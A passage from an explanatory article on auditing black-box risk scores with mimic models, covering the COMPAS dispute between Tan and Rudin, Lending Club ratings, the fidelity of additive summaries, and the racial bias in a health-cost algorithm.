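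Reoffending here means a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets and missed court hearings. An arrest depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop, so Tan and colleagues warn that the recorded outcomes may be biased against Black defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found another fault in the file. ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people who had not reoffended but not for those who had. The court records end on 1 April 2016, so people scored after 1 April 2014 are in the file only if they reoffended. As a result, the main two-year file has over 40% more reoffenders than it should. Removing the extra reoffenders would lower the reoffending rate from 45% to about 37%.

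The fault matters less for an audit that compares curves. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, they add about 0.34 (the logarithm of 1.4) to everyone's log-odds, which changes the outcome model's starting value but not its curves. But the extra reoffenders all reoffended fairly quickly, so they may differ from the others.

### Where the score and the outcomes differ

Tan and colleagues compared the curves of their mimic and outcome models for four features:

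| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Prior offences | The two curves agree over most of the range |
| Race | The score puts Black defendants higher, and white defendants lower, than the outcomes support |
| Sex | The score puts women higher, and men lower, than the outcomes support |
| Age 20 to 70 | The two curves are very similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | The mimic model predicts low risk, while the outcome model puts risk at its highest |
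| Age above 70 | The curves differ, and their intervals do not overlap |

The result for women has the best support because a simpler check agrees with it. ProPublica found that, among people with high-risk scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. This check uses only sex, score and outcome, so missing features can't explain the difference. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

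A score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk if women reoffend less often than men with the same questionnaire answers. If that were the whole explanation, the mimic model's curve for sex would be flat. Tan and colleagues instead found that sex had opposite effects in the two models, so women probably also differ from men with similar records on something that the COMPAS questionnaire covers but the file omits.

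The race result agrees with ProPublica's own regression, which found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to score above "low" than white defendants of similar age, sex, prior offences, current charge and later reoffending. But the estimated effect of race on reoffending is uncertain, since different fitting methods give quite different values on these records. The simple check that supports the result for women doesn't support this one, because among defendants who scored above "low", 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both results can be true, because the curves compare people with similar records, while the percentages compare people with similar scores.

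The results for the youngest and oldest defendants are based on few people. Of the fewer than 7,000 defendants in the audit data, 3% are 18 to 20 (at most about 210 people) and 0.5% are over 70 (at most about 35). If 20% of 35 people reoffend, the margin of error on their log-odds of reoffending is about ±0.8.

### Four possible explanations

Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons why the curves might differ and say that they can't tell which is right without further tests:

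- **Too few cases.** The company's training data, the audit data or both may contain few people of a certain kind, such as the very young, the very old or women, who make up 19% of the file.
- **A simpler or more complex formula.** When Tan and colleagues added pairwise terms, they found strong interactions between being very young and sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in jail. If COMPAS can't represent such interactions, it might lower the score of all very young people to avoid overrating some of them.
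- **Deliberate simplicity.** Outcomes above 70 are so uncertain that the company may have chosen a simple rule for that range.
- **Missing features.** COMPAS may use information that is absent from the file and that interacts with the recorded features.

Length of stay is an awkward feature for this audit. If it refers to the jail stay that began at booking, nobody knew it when the defendant was scored. The score may even have affected it, since the county used COMPAS to decide whom to release. In that case, the mimic model would be predicting the score from one of its consequences.

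### How much of the score the mimic model explains

No mimic model reproduced COMPAS well. Judging the size of the errors requires knowing how widely the scores vary. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook from Elements of Data Science, counts how many of 7,214 defendants received each score from 1 to 10. The counts give an average of 4.51 and a standard deviation of 2.86, so predicting the average score for everyone would give an RMSE of 2.86. The last column compares each model's squared error with the square of 2.86, but the comparison is approximate because the audit used a slightly smaller sample.

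| Mimic model | RMSE in points | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.11 | 45% |
| Additive model, curves only | 2.01 | 50% |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 2.00 | 51% |
| Random forest | 2.02 | 50% |

About half of the variation in COMPAS scores is unexplained. Rounding the scores to whole numbers accounts for only about 1% of the variance. In the Chicago data, by contrast, age alone explains most of the variation.

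Tan and colleagues conclude that missing features are a more pressing problem than sample size. ProPublica's data included another 3,000 people with scores but no outcomes, and adding them to the mimic model's training data lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. The additive form isn't the cause of the error either, since a random forest can use any interaction and does no better.

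The correlation between the two models' errors, about 0.115, supports the same conclusion. If unrecorded features caused all of the mimic model's error, at this correlation they would account for only 1.3% of the outcome model's squared error. That share is still enough to separate two equal-sized groups of defendants with reoffending rates of about 40% and 50%.

The average racial difference in scores is statistically precise despite the low fidelity. With an error of 2 points per person, the difference between the averages for 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants has a margin of about ±0.11 points. The cause of the difference remains uncertain, because race may be standing in for any of the unrecorded features.

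### The missing questionnaire answers

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object mainly that Tan and colleagues' analysis is invalid because so many inputs are missing. They think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right kind of model, because the company's guide describes COMPAS as a sum of terms.

COMPAS collects 137 items. It combines some of them into subscales, which are partial scores for topics such as drug use, and adds these to terms for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. There is one score for reoffending in general and another for violent reoffending. Rudin and colleagues counted how many of each subscale's items they could find in public records, including probation data that they added themselves:

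| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

The general score therefore draws on 26 items besides the two ages, and 22 of them are missing. If the missing answers are correlated with age, a fitted age curve absorbs part of their effect. The curve then describes how average scores vary with age among people with similar records, which can be very different from the age term in the formula.

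### Reconstructing the age term

Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the age term without modelling the missing items. Suppose the formula gives every 30-year-old −1.86, and other items, such as prior arrests, drug problems or unemployment, can only add to that. Then no 30-year-old can score below −1.86, and someone with nothing to add scores exactly that. The lowest raw score at each age is therefore the age term, however many of the other items are missing.

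They plotted raw scores against age and fitted connected straight lines along the lower edge, using 100 people with no recorded criminal history before their first arrest. They left out fewer than ten people whose scores lay clearly below the edge, assuming their ages were wrong. The resulting age term for the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to about 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. It is −1.19 at 18 and −2.28 at 40. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gave −2.24 at 40.

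The method depends on four assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms.
- Only the terms for current age and age at first arrest can be negative.
- The lowest score at a given age belongs to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose other terms are all zero.
- The data contain at least one such person at most ages.

Rudin and colleagues could check the last assumption fully for criminal involvement but not for the two subscales with no data. If, for example, every 18-year-old gets at least 0.1 for lack of work experience, the lower edge at 18 is 0.1 too high and the curve starts too steeply. But this is unlikely to explain the whole bend, because if the true age term were a straight line with the slope found after 50, it would be −1.91 at 18, and every 18-year-old would need at least 0.7 from those two subscales.

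The people on the edge were first arrested at their current age, so the reconstructed curve also includes the term for age at first arrest. It may not describe a 40-year-old who was first arrested at 20.

In this reconstruction, the age term is highest at 18, while the mimic model predicts low risk at 18 and 19. Both results can be right because the age term falls by only 0.11 from 18 to 20. If the unrecorded drug and employment questions add over 0.11 more to the average raw score of 20-year-olds than to that of 18-year-olds with similar records, the 20-year-olds' average is higher, and a mimic model's age curve can rise even though the formula's age term falls. So the mimic curve can't show that COMPAS treats being 18 as a sign of low risk.

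### Race after removing the age term

Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica's race result is unreliable because its regression divided age into only three groups: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Black defendants in the data are younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so the race term could reflect age differences within each group. This criticism doesn't apply to Tan and colleagues, whose models fit a detailed curve for age.

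To test race more directly, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the reconstructed age term from the raw score and predicted the remainder with and without race. These are the RMSEs for the general score:

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. They expected the missing subscales to be strongly correlated with race, so if those subscales mattered a lot, adding race should have improved the predictions substantially.

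But a small change in RMSE can correspond to a noticeable difference between groups. With boosted trees, adding race lowers the squared error by 0.015. If this came entirely from a fixed gap between Black defendants, who are about half of the data, and everyone else, the gap would be about 0.25 points in the raw score. In young adults, the reconstructed age term falls by the same amount over about four and a half years of age. Adding race also lowers the error for all four methods on both the general and the violence score, so the improvement is probably not chance.

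The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Both are compatible with Black defendants getting somewhat higher scores than others with similar records, and neither shows that the formula uses race. The difference in scores could come from the questions about work, education and drugs. Rudin and colleagues warn that relying heavily on such questions could produce the kind of bias one might want to avoid.

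### A score based on age alone

ProPublica's best-known finding was that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants above "low" risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Rudin and colleagues tried a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. The rule wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, and wrongly cleared white defendants about 10 points more often. These gaps arise because a larger share of the Black defendants are young, so such gaps don't show that a score uses race.

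According to the published paper's abstract, the age rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. This overstates the result, because the gaps for COMPAS are 21 and 20 points, about twice those for the age rule. According to the 2018 version, COMPAS seems more unfair than age alone, but a simple model using age and prior offences matches it.

### The company's reply

The company, equivant, had already objected to the figure of 137 in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said that most of the items assess defendants' needs, such as treatment, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". It probably counts a whole subscale as one input, since the guide's formula for the violence score has two ages and three subscales. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that at most 26 of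 the 137 items affect the violence score. This correction does not affect their objection to the mimic model, because the public data still lack most of the items behind the general score.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company in 2020. *Broader Issues* quotes several of their points and answers them:

- **The formula in the guide.** Jackson and Mendoza called it an informal description for practitioners and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that the company does transform age, as their curve suggests.
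- **Age at first arrest.** Rudin and colleagues had tested whether age still mattered after they subtracted the age term, but they left age at first arrest in every model. Since the two ages are correlated, the test could have missed a remaining effect of age. They answer that they could find no separate effect of age at first arrest.
- **Arrests and charges.** COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the lower edge for criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore be partly a result of using the wrong counts.
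- **Secrecy.** Jackson and Mendoza said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that defendants don't have this access.

The published paper also lists people whose scores look too low, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who received the lowest violence score. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone entered information incorrectly or left it out, though they can't confirm this. Such mistakes would also make COMPAS harder to imitate, so missing features may not account for all of the unexplained variation.

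### What each side has shown

Tan and colleagues showed how average COMPAS scores in Broward County differ between people with similar recorded features. Their finding that the score overstates women's risk is convincing because ProPublica found the same in a direct check. The racial difference in the scores is probably also real, but its size relative to the outcomes depends on the fitting method. They take the agreement on prior offences as a sign that the mimic model is faithful, but this evidence is weaker than they suggest because the curve for prior offences could also include effects of drug use or unemployment.

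Rudin and colleagues have shown that the mimic model's curves can't be read as parts of the COMPAS formula. They have good evidence that age doesn't enter the formula as a straight line, and the company seems to concede this in its reply. The exact numbers are less certain, because they depend on subscales that only the company and its clients can check. They also show that one can predict COMPAS scores almost as well without race, but this doesn't rule out a moderate racial difference.

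The company has corrected some details about its inputs but has not published the weights. The company, or an agency with full access, could settle the question about age by scoring the same answers at 18 and at 20. For race, either could add the subscale scores to the audit data and see how much of the difference remains.

Any answer would apply first to the version Broward County used in 2013 and 2014. According to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, COMPAS has been updated many times since 1996, and the company now offers a revised version called COMPAS-R Core.

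### Mortgages in the Lending Club ratings

The Lending Club audit had better data. Tan and colleagues used loans issued from 2007 to 2011 that had since matured, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They believed their sample resembled the data the lender would have used, and they tested for a missing key feature and found no sign of one.

The mimic model was also more faithful. On a scale from 2 to 36, the RMSE was 3.27 for a linear model, 2.60 for a model with curves, and 2.52 for a model with curves and pairwise terms. The last model's squared error was 41% lower than the linear model's, so the rating clearly depends nonlinearly on some features. A random forest had an RMSE of 2.48, only slightly lower, so the additive model missed little that a more flexible model could find in the same features.

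The most interesting difference was in the heat map for year of issue and home ownership. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than for later loans. At its largest, this interaction added about 0.2 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by 1.22. The mimic model showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously and with a delay when the economy changed.

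This explanation is plausible, but the outcome model was trained on all five years of loans, including defaults that happened long after the lender had issued its ratings. A lender rating a borrower in early 2007 could not have used those defaults, however often it updated its model. Some of the difference may therefore reflect an unforeseeable crisis.

If Lending Club was slow to learn from the crisis, its ratings should also have become harsher on borrowers with mortgages after 2008, when their extra risk had already faded from the outcomes. If the ratings instead showed a weaker effect than the outcomes did in every year, the lender may have given mortgages too little weight throughout, or noise in the ratings may have flattened the mimic model's heat map.

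## Checking that the mimic model represents the black box

An additive mimic model produces a curve for every feature even if the black box is not additive. Before reading the curves, an auditor needs to know the mimic model's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the black box's scores, and for which people it does so poorly. The auditor also needs to know what the curves mean when the black box contains interactions, because they can then be drawn in more than one reasonable way.

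### Why a non-additive model has no single additive summary

Suppose a black box multiplies two features, F = x₁x₂. For any additive model, the sum

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

is zero, because every curve value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the product, it is 1. So no two curves can match the product at all four points. Every additive summary is wrong somewhere, and different methods put the errors in different places.

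Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared several such methods. The final version of the study appeared in 2023. Three of the methods work like this:

- Partial dependence gives everyone in the data the same value of x₁, leaves their other features alone and averages the black box's predictions. Repeating this for each value of x₁ traces out a curve.
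- Shapley values divide one person's prediction among the features. The method adds the person's features one at a time, averaging over those it has not yet added, and credits each feature with the resulting change, averaged over all possible orders. Averaging these credits over everyone with the same x₁ gives a curve.
- Distillation chooses the curves whose sum has the smallest average squared error against the black box's predictions.

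Now let x₁ and x₂ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are independent, all three methods give flat curves. Among people with x₁ = 2, for example, x₂ is negative as often as it is positive, so the predictions average zero. With enough data, the three methods agree for any black box whose features are independent, because each curve then shows the average prediction at each feature value. In this example, the curves do not show the product, and the only sign of it is the mimic model's poor fidelity.

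If the features have a correlation of 0.5, the methods disagree. People with x₁ = 2 now have an average x₂ of 1, so their average prediction is 2, compared with 0.5 for the whole population. Each method handles this difference of 1.5 in its own way:

- Partial dependence assigns x₁ = 2 to everyone, including people whose x₂ is negative. The predictions still average zero, so the curve stays flat.
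- For someone with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, adding x₁ first changes the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0, and adding it second changes it from 0 to 2. The Shapley value is the average of −0.5 and +2, which is +0.75.
- Distillation gives x₁ = 2 a contribution of +1.2. The curve for x₂ contributes another 0.3 on average for these people, which makes up the full 1.5.

For a correlation of r, the definitions give these curves:

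| Method | Curve for each feature | Share of variance reproduced when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0% |
| Averaged Shapley values | r(x² − 1)/2 | 55% |
| Distillation | r(x² − 1)/(1 + r²) | 64% |

The distilled curves are the best additive imitation of the scores, but they don't show what happens when only x₁ changes. The curve for x₁ rises by 1.2 between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, yet raising x₁ from 1 to 2 would lower the prediction for the half of the population whose x₂ is negative. The curve also depends on who is in the data, and would be flat if the company used the same formula where the two features were unrelated.

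Partial dependence and Shapley values require the black box to score made-up combinations of features, some of which may never occur in reality. An auditor who has only a file of past scores can't use either method on the black box itself, so distillation is the remaining option.

### Fidelity on five datasets

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the same study, measured how well each method imitates a neural network. They trained a network with two layers of 512 units on each of five datasets. The table gives the RMSE between each summary and the network's output, which is in log-odds for the last three datasets:

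| Dataset | Distilled, trees | Distilled, splines | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 |
| Telescope signals | 1.78 | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Credit risk | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The distilled models have the lowest error in every row, as expected, because only they minimise this error directly. Trees and splines do about equally well.

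The pneumonia results show why a summary's accuracy can't be used to measure its fidelity to the network. All four summaries predict actual deaths about equally well, with AUCs of 0.821 to 0.823, but the distilled ones are clearly closer to the network. Even these typically differ from it by 0.35 in log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 10.86% into 14.7%.

The final version also tested summaries that can represent interactions. This table shows how well the network and three models distilled from it predict the real outcomes:

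| Dataset | Measure | Network | Curves only | Curves and pairs | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | RMSE | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loan scores | RMSE | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Telescope signals | AUC | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Credit risk | AUC | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.782 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that summaries with interactions tend to be more accurate. That is true of the bike data, where the effect of the hour depends on the day. Demand peaks from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. on working days, but in the middle of the day at weekends. A single curve for the hour averages these two patterns. On the other datasets the advantage is smaller or absent, and the decision tree does worse than the curves on three of the five.

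The bike tree that reached an RMSE of 0.60 must also have been far too large to read, since a tree six levels deep, with 64 leaves, had an RMSE of 1.0. Pairwise terms gave the same accuracy as the larger tree and can still be drawn as heat maps.

### Experiments with a known answer

Tan and colleagues used artificial data, with features spread evenly between −1 and 1, to see what happens to an interaction that the curves can't show. When the formula behind the data had no interactions, the mimic model's RMSE against the network was about 0.08. When they added three interaction terms, including x₁x₂, the RMSE rose to 0.35, but the curve for x₂ hardly changed. The product x₁x₂ has a standard deviation of one third, so it alone can account for about nine tenths of the new squared error.

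In another experiment, the team trained a network on the pneumonia measurements after doctors had divided them into ranges in the 1990s. They then trained a mimic model on the network's outputs and the original, undivided measurements. The mimic model's curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate had steps at the doctors' cut-points, although the model had not been given the ranges. In the same way, an auditor might discover that a company sorts applicants into age bands.

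Correlated features make it harder to tell which feature an effect comes from. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of bike rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. The mimic model showed a bump in both the temperature curve and the curve for "feeling" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with actual temperature. They also tested humidity, which is only weakly correlated with the other features. When they raised rentals at humidities of 55 to 65, the bump appeared in the humidity curve as intended.

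Other explanation methods have similar problems. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested several, including partial dependence and a popular Shapley method, on thousands of artificial tasks where each feature's true contribution was known. All of them eventually credited the wrong features, especially when the model used interactions.

### Can people use the curves?

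A faithful summary is of little use if nobody can read it. Tan and colleagues recruited 50 people for a user study. They describe them as machine learning practitioners, but the participants were PhD students in technical subjects or people with a degree who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw one summary of the bike-rental network and answered questions about it. In the main comparison, 24 people saw either five curves or a decision tree four levels deep:

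| Task | Curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the two most important features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a change in temperature | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time taken | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

People who used the curves did better on every task, but each group had only about 12 people. Four people found the error with the curves, compared with one without them. The difference in ranking all five features is less likely to be due to chance.

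Another 14 people saw smaller versions with two features. All seven who had the tree correctly calculated the effect of a temperature change, compared with one of the seven who had curves. Reading a difference off a graph is harder than following two branches of a tree, which matters in audits because the size of a difference is often the main question.

Six people saw a linear model with two features. They finished fastest, in about five minutes, and all six said that demand rises with the hour. That answer is incomplete because the model, though easy to read, had low fidelity, and a straight line can't show the two rush hours.

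### Fidelity can differ between groups

Average fidelity can hide a mimic model that works badly for some people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained neural networks on four datasets and then trained additive models to imitate their yes/no predictions. For each group, they measured how often the two models agreed. This is how far agreement in the worst-served group fell below the average:

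| Prediction | Groups compared | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race (2 groups) | 0.2 |
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.2 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (5 groups) | 13.5 |

Three of the shortfalls are small, but an auditor who checked only the average would have missed the fourth. When the black box was a logistic regression, which is already additive in log-odds, no shortfall exceeded 0.9 points. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Giving small groups more weight in training did not reliably help, although the researchers tested this on decision-tree mimics, not additive ones. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) examines similar disparities in explanations of single predictions.

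For a fairness audit, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Suppose a black box gives group A an average score of 6.0 and group B an average of 5.0. If the mimic model's scores are on average 0.3 too low for A and 0.2 too high for B, its averages are 5.7 and 5.2, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the mimic model's gap between two groups differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the mimic model's mean errors on those groups.

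Their models did not use race or sex as inputs. In Distill-and-Compare, the mimic model does include race, and a fully fitted race curve makes the mean error zero for each racial group in the training data. This prevents mean error from distorting comparisons between racial groups, but not between smaller groups, such as Black women under 25 and white women under 25. Individual errors can still be larger in one group than in another.

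Explanations of single predictions have a related weakness. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the black box's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME had better average fidelity than a competing method but did worse on the cases its explanation describes. LIME's error on those cases was typically 1.3 times as large as the competing method's, and six times as large on one credit dataset.

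### Distilling recent models

Fidelity in recent studies ranges from almost perfect to very poor. Most of these studies report R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the mimic model reproduces.

Liu and Yang, whose test of GPT-6 Astra on stroke models was described earlier, also had an analyst write an imitation of each model. The analyst's formula had 42 terms, 40 of them for single features, and its average R² was 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were more faithful, with an R² of 0.976, but harder to read, with a median of 128 terms. Neural networks were the hardest type of model to imitate, with an R² of 0.925 for the analyst and 0.941 for GPT-6 Astra.

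A control policy proved much harder to mimic. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network policy, learned by trial and error, that decides when a Belgian offshore wind farm should depart from its planned output to help balance the grid. An EBM trained to copy the policy's decisions had an R² of only 0.61, and a decision tree three levels deep had 0.45. In simulations, though, the EBM cut the farm's imbalance costs by 89%, compared with 93% for the original policy. A copy with low fidelity can therefore be a good replacement for a black box, but it is less useful for an audit, which examines what the original does, including any decisions that the copy leaves out.

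Auditing a language model also requires choosing features, since its input is text. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) studied a small language model that grades school essays. They described each essay by 61 measurable features, such as average sentence length, and compared several ways of reproducing the grades before interpreting any of them. Random forests did best, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95, but a forest can't be interpreted directly, so they had to explain it with Shapley values. Many of the 61 features are combinations of others, so the resulting rankings depend on how the method divides credit among them.

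*LAMP* (2025) fitted linear formulas to the behaviour of language models around individual texts. For Mistral Large, the R² was between 0.20 and 0.30 on three tasks. The paper attributes the low values partly to the model's confidence, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely vary and leave little variation for a linear formula to reproduce.

Using made-up cases avoids some of these problems. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three older language models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 made-up patients, described by age, sex, race and a blood test. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the standard medical equation, which is additive on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of that equation, which doctors have abandoned, raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%. The fitted formulas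 raised it by 15.3% for GPT-4, 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overestimating kidney function can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease.

The researchers drew each feature independently, so the effect of race can't come from a correlation with age or the blood test, as it could in real records. Their evidence that the formulas match the black box is weaker. The formula for GPT-4 gives an average estimate of 111.0, compared with 111.7 from GPT-4, but fitted formulas usually match the average. They also showed that a similar formula for heart disease predicts real illness slightly better than standard risk calculators, but this tests the formula's accuracy, not how closely it matches the black box.

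### Six checks for an auditor

*SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, warns that the owner of a black box could supply explanations that make an unfair model look fair, so it matters who builds the mimic model and whether outsiders can repeat the checks. These are best run on cases that the mimic model did not train on:

1. **Compare the error with the spread of the scores.** R² equals 1 − RMSE²/SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. An RMSE of 2 points is poor on COMPAS's ten-point scale, where it leaves about half the variation unexplained, but would be excellent on a scale from 0 to 500 with widely spread scores. Even a high R² can hide an important effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.86 and one tenth of people get an extra half point because of their group, that half point accounts for only 0.3% of the variance.
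2. **Measure the error in each protected group.** Report both the mean error and the RMSE, and include combinations such as race with age where there are enough people.
3. **Add pairwise terms.** If the error falls sharply, as it did for bike rentals, the curves alone are misleading and the heat maps belong in the audit, after purification. If it hardly changes, either there are no strong pairwise interactions or the search has missed them.
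4. **Train a stronger, unreadable model on the same scores.** If it does much better, the additive form is the problem. If it does no better, as with COMPAS, the likely causes are noise or missing features, and the test for missing features can help to tell them apart. For the wind farm policy, LightGBM reached an R² of 0.72, against 0.61 for the EBM. The additive form therefore explains some of the EBM's error but probably not most of it.
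5. **Refit on different samples.** The curves should keep their shape, and so should the list of pairs. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, had FAST, the usual search for pairs, choose eight interactions from samples of different sizes. With 400 cases, only 60% of its choices matched those it made with 500. Their own method, which extracts interactions from a tabular foundation model and adds them to an EBM, matched 75%.
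6. **Send new queries to the black box, if it accepts them.** Changing one feature and nothing else shows directly whether a curve is right. In the credit data, Tan and colleagues found that predictions rose with the number of months since a customer last opened an account, when they should have fallen. They gave every case a range of values for this feature, and the network's predictions rose in 70% of cases. The curve was right about the average but not about the other 30%.

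Being able to query the black box matters most when a fault affects few people. In eight of their stroke models, Liu and Yang lowered the predicted log-odds by 1.0 for a group defined by two or three conditions, such as an age limit combined with a symptom, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Each group contained 6% to 13% of patients, and a mostly additive formula can express such a fault only in part. Yet for the logistic regressions, including the two with this fault, the R² of the analyst's formula never fell below 0.968. GPT-6 Astra, which could choose its own queries, found the fault in all 24 of its audits of these eight models. An auditor with only a file of past scores can look for such groups among the mimic model's largest errors, if the file includes enough people from those groups.

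## Deciding whether a difference is unfair

In the earlier invented example, belonging to a group added 0.30 to the log-odds in the mimic model and 0.10 in the outcome model. Even if the interval for this difference excludes zero and fidelity is high, the score may still be fair. That depends on what the outcomes measure, where the difference comes from, what happens to people with high scores, and which kind of equality matters, which is not a statistical question.

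### When the outcome is a poor measure

Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% of those in group B. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%, a difference of 0.54 in log-odds. A score that reproduces these rates puts A 0.54 above B, as does the outcome model, so the audit finds nothing wrong. A score that rated the two groups equally, as their behaviour warrants, would appear to favour A.

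Something similar happened with a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The score predicts a patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, and race is not an input. These are the averages for patients with the same score or in the same band of scores:

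| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicts cost almost equally well for the two groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they face more barriers to care and trust it less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimates how ill they are. An audit that uses cost as the outcome would probably show little difference between the race curves, while one that uses chronic conditions should show that the score rates Black patients too low. Low scores are harmful here because patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for the programme.

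To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients above that cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could achieve this, because the simulation uses illnesses that nobody knew about when the patients were scored. A more realistic test trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome:

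| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome the model was trained to predict almost doubled the share of Black patients and made its cost predictions modestly less accurate. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores, and training the model to predict a combination of health and cost instead reduced this excess to 7,758.

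### Which way arrest records err

Arrest records probably make Black defendants look worse for drug offences, but this shouldn't be assumed for all offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite evidence that white people are at least as likely to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

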